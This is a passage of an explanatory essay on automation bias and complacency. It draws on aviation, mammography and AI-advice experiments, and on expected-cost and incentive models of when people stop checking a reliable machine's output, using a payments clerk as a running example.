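# How trust in reliable machines displaces people's own checks

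## What does it mean to rely on a machine instead of checking for yourself?

Psychologists, engineers and, more recently, computer scientists study how people rely on automation. They look at people who work with a machine that does part of their judging for them, such as an autopilot, a program that reads medical scans or a language model that drafts a legal brief. Most of these machines are right most of the time, which is why people use them. But after months of correct outputs, people may check less themselves and miss the error when the machine is wrong. People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from a reliable machine.

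Suppose a clerk at a mid-sized company approves about 200 payments to suppliers a day. Before she sees a payment, a program compares the invoice with the purchase order, the supplier's bank details and past payments, and marks it "pay" or "hold". If one mark in a thousand is wrong, she sees about one wrong mark a week. She can follow the mark, or she can compare the invoice with the order herself or ring the supplier on the number in the company's own files. Either of these is a check, meaning her own examination by means that do not depend on the source of the output. Rereading the program's summary of the invoice takes time but checks very little, because any mistake the program made in reading the invoice will also be in the summary.

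### Reliance, trust and reliability

When the clerk presses the button without opening the invoice, she relies on the program. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output, whatever one feels about it. Trust is the attitude that leads someone to rely on another without checking each time. Reliability is a fact about the program, here its 999 correct marks in a thousand, and doesn't depend on what the clerk knows about it.

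Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Philosophers have proposed more demanding definitions, the strongest of which involve letting a better judge's verdict replace one's own reasons, but Lee and See's definition is enough to describe the clerk's case.

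Each of the three can change while the others stay the same. When the queue doubles in the last week of the quarter, the clerk stops opening invoices. She now relies on the program more, though neither her opinion of it nor the program itself has changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions a harder case, in which a person thinks little of a system but has to rely on it anyway. The clerk would be in that position if she thought little of the program but a quota left her no time to open invoices.

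Now suppose a friend at another firm tells her about a fraud that a similar program let through. She is uneasy for days but keeps pressing the button at the same rate, so only her trust has changed. Later a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the program begins to misread the totals, raising its error rate to one in fifty. The program is now much less reliable, but nothing on her screen looks different, so she has no reason to trust it less or change what she does.

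There is laboratory evidence that people can rely on a machine even when they underestimate how reliable it is. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka described an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could err and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. In a questionnaire afterwards, those with the aid estimated on average that it had notified them of about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

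Participants answered the questionnaire after the session, so it cannot show what they believed while a gauge was in the red. Some may have rated the aid lower only after they noticed a mistake. Still, asking people how much they trust a machine seems a poor way to find out whether they will check it. Raees and Papangelis draw a similar conclusion from more recent experiments with AI advice.

### Too much reliance and too little

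Skitka's participants gave more correct responses over the whole session with the aid than without it (88.67 out of 100, against 83.68). Relying on the aid helped overall, even though it produced misses that rarely occurred otherwise. Overreliance therefore can't be defined simply as failing to check.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught. For example, a supplier bills a company twice for one delivery, and the company's program marks the second bill "pay". The ledger on the clerk's other screen shows that the company already paid for the delivery in March. If the clerk approves the second payment, she has over-relied on the program. If a fraudster had instead forged the order and the delivery note so well that nothing she could check would have exposed them, approving the payment would not be overreliance, even though the company would lose the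 same amount of money.

Many researchers use a looser definition. Raees and Papangelis count any acceptance of incorrect advice. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) include delegating a task that a person should not have delegated, and they stress that overreliance is an action, not a feeling. The looser definition is easier to score in an experiment, where the experimenter knows every right answer, but the narrower one is fairer to someone at work who doesn't have those answers.

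Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output in favour of a worse judgement. A bill is four times the usual size because it covers a whole year, and the program correctly marks it "pay". The clerk holds it on a hunch, and the supplier waits three weeks for its money. Lee and See cite a real case in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse", and both terms are still used.

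Calibrated trust lies between the two errors. Lee and See describe it as trust that matches what the machine can do, and they add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the clerk would trust a program that errs once in a thousand payments about as much as one that errs once in fifty, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the machine. Suppose the program is nearly perfect on domestic invoices and weak on those in foreign currency. A clerk who judges the program only as a whole may be roughly right about its average accuracy but will still trust it too much on every foreign bill.

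A person can trust a system as much as its accuracy warrants and still not know which payment is wrong. Raees and Papangelis therefore adopt a stricter standard for "appropriate reliance": a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is merely complying, even if the results are good. The clerk who always presses the button is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the company would do as well without her. Whether she is at fault depends on how much effort a check takes and how much a wrong payment costs.

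### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and discount information that contradicts it. Skitka and her collaborators sorted the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, the bank account number on an invoice differs from the one on file, and a clerk with both numbers in front of her does not notice because the program did not flag the difference. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the machine advised it. For example, the program marks a genuine bill "hold: duplicate", and the clerk cancels it even though the two order numbers plainly differ.

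The misses in Skitka's experiment were omission errors. She also tested for commission errors by having the aid recommend, on six occasions, a response that the gauges or the map contradicted. Participants knew that the instruments were accurate and the aid was not perfect, so they should have followed the instruments every time. They followed the aid on 3.92 of the six occasions on average, 23.1 per cent of them followed it on all six, and only one participant never did. These were students earning course credit on a simplified task with no real danger, so the rates should not be generalised to working pilots. The result does establish that plainly telling people the aid can be wrong does not by itself stop them from following it against better information.

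Complacency means monitoring a machine less than its actual chance of failure warrants. It describes how someone behaves over time, so a person can be complacent even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a clerk might check one in every hundred invoices that a machine processes, which may be sensible while errors are rare. If the invoice layout changes and errors become common, a clerk who keeps checking at that rate is complacent, even in a week when every payment happens to be correct.

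Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate topics, according to Parasuraman and Manzey. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), tried to explain both through attention. They found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If so, whether the clerk checks the machine may depend as much on other tasks, such as answering the telephone, as on her conscientiousness.

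"Overreliance" and "complacency" describe how much someone relied on a machine compared with how much reliance it warranted, but they don't specify the cause. Both words sound like faults of character, which makes training or a reprimand seem like the remedy. But a person can study a payment carefully and still miss an error because the program's flags drew her attention to another part of the page.

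### Four kinds of warning

A warning is any sign that the machine may be wrong now. The clerk can meet one in four forms:

- An alarm: the bank's system shows a red notice that the supplier's account number has failed verification.
- A contrary reading or observation: the ledger shows a payment in March against the same invoice number.
- Another person's objection: the warehouse manager writes that the goods never arrived.
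- Her own doubt: the amount looks wrong to her and she cannot say why.

An alarm reaches her without any effort on her part, but an alarm from the same program will share that program's blind spots. A contrary reading has no effect unless she looks at it, as with the gauges in Skitka's experiment. The warehouse manager can answer questions, but the manager's rank and reputation in the company may influence her more or less than the quality of the objection does. A doubt has no source she could point to if someone asked why she had held up a payment. None of these proves the program wrong, since alarms can be false and colleagues can be mistaken.

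### Goodhart's law

The clerk cannot inspect how the program works, so she judges it by what she can see, including its track record (the past outputs from which people judge how reliable a source is), a reviewer's rating and perhaps the confident wording of its notes. These features are trust signals, which people use to infer that a source deserves trust. The inference holds only as long as sources with those features are more often right, and that can change.

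The best-known statement of how reliable indicators break down comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a measure of the money in the economy) that had so far moved most steadily with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a banking blog, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls that many of these relationships between money and income had broken down by 1975. The breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. McIntyre (2000) gives the usual explanation, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. So when a central bank tries to control one kind of money, business moves to another.

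Goodhart made the point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first reference to the law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*. He said he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and was surprised by how well known it became.

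The version most people quote comes from Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the audit of British universities. Following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which is less informative about individual students the more everyone expects one.

Strathern's sentence can sound like a case against targets in general, and the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart, given his job, could hardly have meant that. Goodhart's own sentence also makes a weaker claim, about a tendency under pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways the failure happens.

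People decide whether to rely on a machine by looking for signs that have so far accompanied correct answers. Anyone who gains from being trusted can try to produce those signs directly, and the signs may then no longer indicate that the machine is right.

### Where the research came from

Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation psychology in the 1990s. Investigators had attributed many accidents to human error, and the industry responded by automating more of the flying. After a four-year collaboration with Kathleen Mosier at NASA, Skitka reported that the automated aids could create new kinds of human error in place of the old ones. Lee and See describe a case at sea, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground.

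Medical researchers took up the question as software began to suggest diagnoses and mark findings on scans. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate in reading mammograms. The older line of research has also continued. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) takes its cases from Tesla's driving software, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences.

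Ibrahim and colleagues recount that studies of AI-assisted decisions multiplied around 2020. Most borrowed a design from research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. A person who agrees with a machine may already have thought the same, so many experiments record an answer before the advice and another after it. One measure is the share of people who switch to the machine's answer. Another, the weight of advice, divides the change in a person's answer by the gap between their first answer and the machine's. If the clerk guesses that a repair should cost 400 euros, the program estimates 500 and she settles on 475, the weight is 75/100, or 0.75, but neither measure shows whether she was right to change her answer.

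Few studies have measured appropriate reliance by people's actual decisions. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and ended with 22 such studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so they reveal little about how experienced workers rely on machines.

The methods work even less well for language models. The earlier systems mostly produced a label, which a person could accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's text can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion, and that its fluency makes errors hard to spot. They cite lawyers who filed a brief containing six court cases that did not exist. A model also handles so many kinds of task that users may assume it is competent at all of them. If the clerk's program were a language model, it might return a paragraph on why an invoice is in order, with three accurate statements and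 one invented order number. "Accepted" or "rejected" would then no longer describe what she did with it.

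## How does a good record teach people to stop looking?

In her first week with the program, the clerk opens every invoice, and the program's mark almost always matches what she finds. By the third month, she opens about one in ten. She never decided to check less, but each correct mark raised her estimate of the program's reliability. She turned her attention to the telephone and the month-end accounts, which she still has to do by hand.

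People stop looking partly through ordinary inference. Suppose the clerk starts with no idea how reliable the program is, so every accuracy rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely to her. Under Laplace's rule of succession, from probability theory, the chance that the next mark is right after n correct marks in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance is 92 per cent after ten marks and 99.9 per cent after a thousand. Clerks don't do this calculation, but it shows how fast a clean record can justify confidence.

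The rule assumes that she would see any mistake, which stops being true once she checks less. If she opens one invoice in ten, she will come across one of the program's weekly mistakes about every ten weeks. The errors she misses look to her like successes, so her opinion of the program improves partly because she is checking less. Parasuraman and Manzey included this loop in the model in their 2010 review. A skipped check that has no visible bad result makes the next skipped check more likely, while a failure that the person notices makes it less likely.

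### Where trust comes from besides the record

In 2015, Hoff and Bashir reviewed 101 papers on trust in automation and divided that trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk, and how confident the person feels about doing the task alone. Learned trust comes from experience. Some of it exists before the first use, because people have heard about the system or used a similar one, and the rest changes as they watch the system perform.

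Only that last part is a response to the machine's own record, and in many experiments the record is short. Skitka's students had ten minutes of practice and then a little over an hour with the monitoring aid, yet when it contradicted accurate gauges, they followed it about two times in three. They must have brought some of that trust with them. A good record probably builds trust faster in people who already expect computers to be right.

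### What happens to attention

Most later work on complacency starts from experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Using a simplified cockpit display, participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to notice any fault the automation failed to correct. The automation's reliability stayed at either about 88 or about 56 per cent for some participants, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

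After about 20 minutes, participants whose machine's reliability stayed constant detected failures much less often than those whose machine's reliability varied. Overall, the constant group caught roughly a third of the failures and the varying group about four-fifths. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do and the machine's behaviour gave them no reason to keep looking.

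Automation at work seldom fails as often as it did in that experiment. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Participants who also had other tasks were less likely to catch the failure than those who only monitored, and they were less likely to catch a late failure than an early one. Late failures may have been harder to catch because trust builds up over a run of successes, or because participants got tired. People who watch for rare signals get worse at it within half an hour even when they have no machine to trust.

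These results fit Parasuraman and Manzey's view that manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. Sometimes people stop looking at the gauges, but they may also look without taking in what the gauges show. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking, and they still missed failures. If this view is right, a record that the clerk opened an invoice doesn't prove that she checked it. Her eyes may pass over the wrong account number while she thinks about the supplier on hold.

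In Skitka's experiment, the students with an aid did not track the target significantly better in the joystick task than the students without one. This does not fit neatly with the idea that the aid freed their attention for that task, which should have improved their tracking. They also did not find the session easier or report less effort.

Skitka and her collaborators also proposed social explanations, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) summarises. People choose whatever takes the least mental effort. They work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat the computer as another member of the group. They also defer to authority, and a computer can seem like one. The questionnaire offers some support for the idea about group work. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more false prompts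 (0.66). Those who thought the aid often gave wrong directions made fewer mistakes of both kinds. But these correlations come from only 39 students, and someone who has just missed several events may blame the aid.

### Pilots and the false engine fire

Unlike students with a joystick, professional pilots have careers at stake and training to fall back on. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the aircraft's alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

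Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

It seems likely that at least some of the pilots believed they had checked the alarm. Mosier and colleagues noticed that when the pilots described their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs that had not been there. A pilot who knowingly relied on the alarm alone would not need to remember such signs. Acting on a single alarm could also be simple caution, since an airliner can fly with one engine shut down but a real fire may destroy it. However, the pilots did not take that view in writing.

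Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and it may just reflect the habits of careful pilots.

In another study, 75 per cent of crews whose electronic checklist sensed the aircraft's state automatically shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews using a paper checklist. Crews with paper had to read the instruments to complete the list, so checking them was part of the procedure.

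### Radiologists and the wrong rating

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had planned the suggestions. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced chose the right one about 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced about 25 per cent, and the very experienced about 46 per cent, a rough figure because there were only five of them. Experience helped, but even the very experienced did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

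Ten correct suggestions are a short record, and a hospital would soon stop using a product that got 12 out of 40 wrong. The radiologists had enough evidence within an hour or two to distrust this one. Many kept following it, which suggests they were relying on what they had heard about AI in radiology. Hoff and Bashir would class this as trust learned before use.

### Rare targets

People miss rare things even when no machine is helping them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, gave volunteers a simplified version of airport baggage screening, in which they looked for a tool among cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The volunteers who rarely found anything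 learned to give up early, often in less time than it took on average to find a tool.

The effect also appears in clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to the normal workload of a screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set on its own, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12 per cent.

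This complicates the explanation based on trust, because a good machine makes the remaining problems rare. In Skitka's experiment, the students without an aid had to find 100 events themselves, while those with an aid had to find only the six it didn't announce. The difference in misses between the groups could therefore come from trust in the aid, from the rarity of unannounced events, or from both, and the experiment cannot separate them. Similarly, if the clerk's program stops nearly every fraud, she may miss the few that get through even if she has never trusted it, because she hardly ever sees one.

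Rarity probably explains many omission errors, but not all the results. In the 1993 experiments, people caught far fewer failures when reliability was constant than when it varied, though failures were about as common in both conditions, averaged over the groups. Wrong suggestions were not rare for Dratsch's radiologists, who met one in almost a third of the later cases. A false prompt also differs from a missed target because it directs the person to a particular gauge with a claim about what they will find there. The students followed such prompts more often than they missed unannounced events. Trust in the machine's advice seems to explain commission errors better than rarity does.

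### Are these just students in simulators?

Many of these experiments are small, and each participant meets only a handful of critical events, so no single percentage above is precise.

But the basic findings do recur. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false prompts. Those rates are somewhat lower than in the first experiment, and a second person at the screen made no significant difference. The pilots and radiologists made the same kinds of error as the students.

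*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared lower with higher degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. On that evidence, a program that marks an invoice "pay" is riskier than one that shows the invoice beside the order and highlights the differences.

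Most of those 18 experiments used fairly simple simulations. The best-known challenge to the result is an experiment Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2019, which tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test for the trade-off. The dispute matters because plant operators work in teams, have years of experience with their equipment and follow strict procedures, all of which might protect them from it.

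Simulator experiments may also understate the effect, because an aid that fails six times in an hour repeatedly reminds people that it can fail, while the clerk may go for months without a reminder. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the effect exists, and that experts are not immune, than of its size in any particular job. They also don't show that people would do better to check everything, which depends on how much time and effort checking takes.

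### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People also have to decide what a record is evidence of. The clerk watches the program work through a forty-line freight invoice that would have taken her an hour, and concludes that it can read a date. That would be a safe inference about a colleague, because people who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people reason this way about AI in *Human Learning about AI*. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each one was by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it, and it did relatively badly on the ones they found easy.

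The researchers then paid participants to predict, problem by problem, whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would succeed. Predictions for ChatGPT fell as problems got harder for humans, about half as steeply as predictions for a person, though they should not have fallen at all. Participants also raised their opinion of ChatGPT more after a single success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered it more after a single failure on an easy problem than on a hard one.

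Experience does not always correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result of each choice. The AI got 66 per cent of both the easy and the hard problems right, while people got 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of participants were still giving it every problem after 60 rounds, and 55 per cent chose the best policy. When the same AI appeared as a nameless "black box", 15 per cent gave it everything and 73 per cent chose the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and because the two versions differed in several ways, it is unclear which of the differences mattered.

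ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and current ones make few mistakes on school mathematics, but what is hard for them still differs from what is hard for people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged". Early in 2026, these systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A user who has seen only the expert-level answers has little reason to check a system's count.

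The same habit can make people give up on a good machine. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents wrong answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that is usually right. The answers were all equally useless, but some were more like mistakes a person would make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of about 450 parents who saw the more human mistakes, 49 per cent later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of a similar number who saw the stranger ones. In the first group, 3.3 per cent went on to use Dewey, compared with 1.3 per cent in the second, but that comparison rests on only about twenty users in total.

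## When does it make sense to stop checking?

At three minutes per check, the clerk would need ten hours to check a day's 200 payments, so she has to skip some however careful she is. Whether a particular check is worth making depends on the chance p that the program's mark is wrong, the chance d that her check catches an error if there is one, the loss L from an uncaught error, and the cost c of the check, which is mostly her time.

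If she approves a payment without checking, the expected loss (the average over many such payments) is p × L. If she checks, she spends c every time and still misses some errors, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking therefore reduces the expected loss by p × d × L, and she should check only if that is greater than c.

Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of errors (d = 0.9), an uncaught error loses $1,000 (L), and a check costs $2 (c), which is three minutes' work at $40 an hour. A check then pays for itself only if the error rate is above c / (d × L), or about 0.22 per cent. The clerk's program errs on 0.1 per cent of payments, so a check saves 90 cents on average and costs $2. On these figures she is right to stop opening ordinary invoices. But she should keep opening the large ones, because at the same error rate a check is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than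 about $2,200. A warning about a particular payment can also justify a check, because it can raise p, the probability of an error.

### How a better machine can let more errors through

Suppose the program marks 0.3 per cent of payments wrongly. That is above the threshold at which checking is worthwhile, so the clerk checks every payment and catches nine errors in ten. Of 10,000 payments, the program marks 30 wrongly and she misses 3 of them. The supplier then reduces the error rate to 0.2 per cent, which is below the threshold, so she stops checking. All 20 wrong marks now get through, nearly seven times as many as before the improvement.

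The total cost still falls. With the old program, each payment cost $2 to check and 30 cents in missed errors, or $2.30 in all. With the new one, nobody checks, and errors cost $2 per payment. As long as one party pays for both the checks and the errors, and always chooses the cheaper option, a lower error rate never raises the total. But L has to include every loss an error causes, which is harder to work out for a missed cancer than for a duplicate bill.

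The rule also treats p as known and constant. If a new invoice layout raised the error rate to one in fifty, as in the earlier example, a clerk who checks nothing would lose the company an average of $4,000 a day without noticing. If she checked ten random invoices a day, at a cost of $20, she would on average find her first wrong mark after about 55 checks, or five to six working days. While the error rate is 0.1 per cent, these checks cost more than they save, but they limit the loss if the program becomes less accurate.

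The value of d also varies. Rereading the program's own summary has a d close to zero, so it is almost never worth even a minute. d probably also falls as machines improve, because rare errors are easier to miss.

### When someone else bears the loss

Companies seldom make an employee pay the full cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong payment still costs the company $1,000, but the clerk loses only the equivalent of about $100, through a smaller bonus and an awkward meeting. She still has to do the checking, so for her it stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 2.2 per cent, ten times the company's threshold.

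The table compares a clerk who bears the full loss with one who bears a tenth of it. Costs are the company's losses plus $2 per check.

| Program's error rate | Full loss: errors missed per 10,000 | Full loss: cost per payment | $100 of the loss: errors missed per 10,000 | $100 of the loss: cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | $5.00 | 30 | $5.00 |
| 2% | 20 | $4.00 | 200 | $20.00 |
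| 0.3% | 3 | $2.30 | 30 | $3.00 |
| 0.2% | 20 | $2.00 | 20 | $2.00 |

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the clerk who bears $100 saves herself 20 cents a payment by not checking. But the company loses $20 a payment, when checking would have kept the cost to $4. A better machine can therefore leave the company worse off. Improving the program from 3 per cent to 2 per cent quadruples the company's cost per payment, and the error rate must fall below 0.5 per cent before the company does better than it did at 3 per cent. The clerk's reasoning is sound, and her trust in the program may match its reliability exactly.

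*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a more general model, in which workers can also do the task by hand and can choose how thoroughly to verify the AI's output. It proves that small differences in how well workers detect errors can produce sharp switches between manual work, delegation with verification and delegation without it. The payment example is similar. When the error rate is 2.5 per cent, checking is worthwhile for a clerk who catches 90 per cent of errors but not for one who catches 70 per cent. The first clerk lets through 25 errors in 10,000 payments. The second doesn't check, so she lets through 250, ten times as many, though she would have missed only 75 if she had checked.

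### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to calling people complacent merely because they miss failures. Someone watching several instruments can check each as often as is worthwhile and still be looking elsewhere when one fails. Moray argued that people are complacent only if they monitor less than the optimum, so researchers have to work out the optimum before blaming anyone. Accident investigators face the same difficulty. Aerossurance's *Complacency* reports Gareth Lock's complaint that a standard system for classifying human error lists complacency as an adverse mental state but doesn't define it.

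*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a calculation of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, which supports the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over the session, when it should have become less efficient if a growing record of success had been making them complacent.

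The objection weakens some of the experiments on complacency much more than others. Molloy and Parasuraman's participants had other work to do and faced one failure in half an hour, so missing it is poor evidence that they looked too rarely. The 1993 comparison of constant and variable reliability is stronger evidence, because failures were about equally common in both conditions and a difference in how often it was best to check is unlikely to explain so large a gap in detection. The objection also only partly weakens the 1997 experiment, because the researchers had put the gauges where participants were already looking. Glancing at a gauge therefore took almost no effort, though taking in what it showed still required attention.

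The objection is weaker for commission errors. Skitka's students could have checked each false prompt at a glance, but they had little to lose, and a small L can make even a glance seem not worth the trouble. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine are harder to excuse, since they violated a standard they later wrote down themselves. In the mammogram experiment, examining the image was the radiologists' whole task, and wrong suggestions were common. The effort of checking could not plausibly justify following those suggestions without looking. Some radiologists may have looked carefully but given the suggestions too much weight, which is an error of judgement rather than monitoring.

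### The contracting paradox

The company could address the split in losses by paying the clerk for accuracy. It can't easily see whether she has examined an invoice, so it would pay a bonus for each payment that turns out to be correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, showed in 2025 that this becomes very expensive as the machine improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

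Checking raises the clerk's chance of earning the bonus only when the program is wrong. If the program errs with probability p and she catches an error with probability d, a check earns her an average of p × d × R, where R is the bonus. For a check that costs her $2 to be worthwhile, R has to exceed $2/(p × d). With d at 0.9, that is $111 when the program errs on 2 per cent of payments, $1,111 at 0.2 per cent and $11,111 at 0.02 per cent. The company also has to pay the bonus on nearly every payment, because nearly every payment is correct whether she checks or not.

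In its summary of the research, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says companies could delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept its failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the clerk's program errs on 0.2 per cent of payments, but every error falls among the 5 per cent of invoices in foreign currency. The error rate among those invoices is 4 per cent, high enough to justify checking them. Checking only those invoices cuts the average cost per payment from $2.00 to 30 cents, with no change in the program's overall accuracy.

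*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models how AI could lead a company to stop paying for careful work. The model assumes that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. The gap in effort between passable and careful work then grows, so the company has to pay more to get careful work. It may instead replace a well-paid job that includes verification and responsibility for quality with a low-paid one that does not, even when the careful job would create more value in total. This result is theoretical and depends on the assumption that AI helps passable work more.

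### Can a cleverer pay scheme get round the paradox?

Bastani and Cachon's result concerns particular kinds of payment. In the ICML paper *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) ask whether any payment scheme based on accuracy can do better. In their model, a worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, where 0 means submitting the AI's output unchanged. Effort costs the worker c(e) and catches an AI error with probability q(e); these functions replace c and d. Each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and improves detection by no more than the last did, and full effort catches every error. The final output is correct with probability 1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

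Linear pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output. Extra effort raises accuracy at a rate of p × q′(e), where p is the AI's error rate and q′(e) is the rate at which effort improves detection. The worker will make that effort only if the extra pay covers its extra cost, c′(e), so the amount paid per correct output must be at least c′(e)/(p × q′(e)). Because almost all outputs are correct and pay cannot fall below zero, expected pay per task must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the company wants. This minimum doubles each time the AI's error rate halves.

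The result also applies to spot checks, in which the company verifies a random sample of ordinary tasks and pays only for those. The AI is right on nearly all the sampled tasks too, so a worker who copies its answers will nearly always pass.

Their second theorem covers every scheme in which pay depends only on which outputs were correct and never falls when another output is correct. That includes bonuses for reaching a target and payment for agreeing with other workers. Under these schemes, the worker's reward must rise with accuracy x at a rate of at least C/(1 − x). Adding up these rates gives a minimum reward that grows with the logarithm of 1/p. For a worker who cares only about average pay, expected pay must be at least C × log(1/p). This minimum has no upper limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but it grows far more slowly than 1/p. If p falls from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent,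 1/p rises a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only a little more than doubles.

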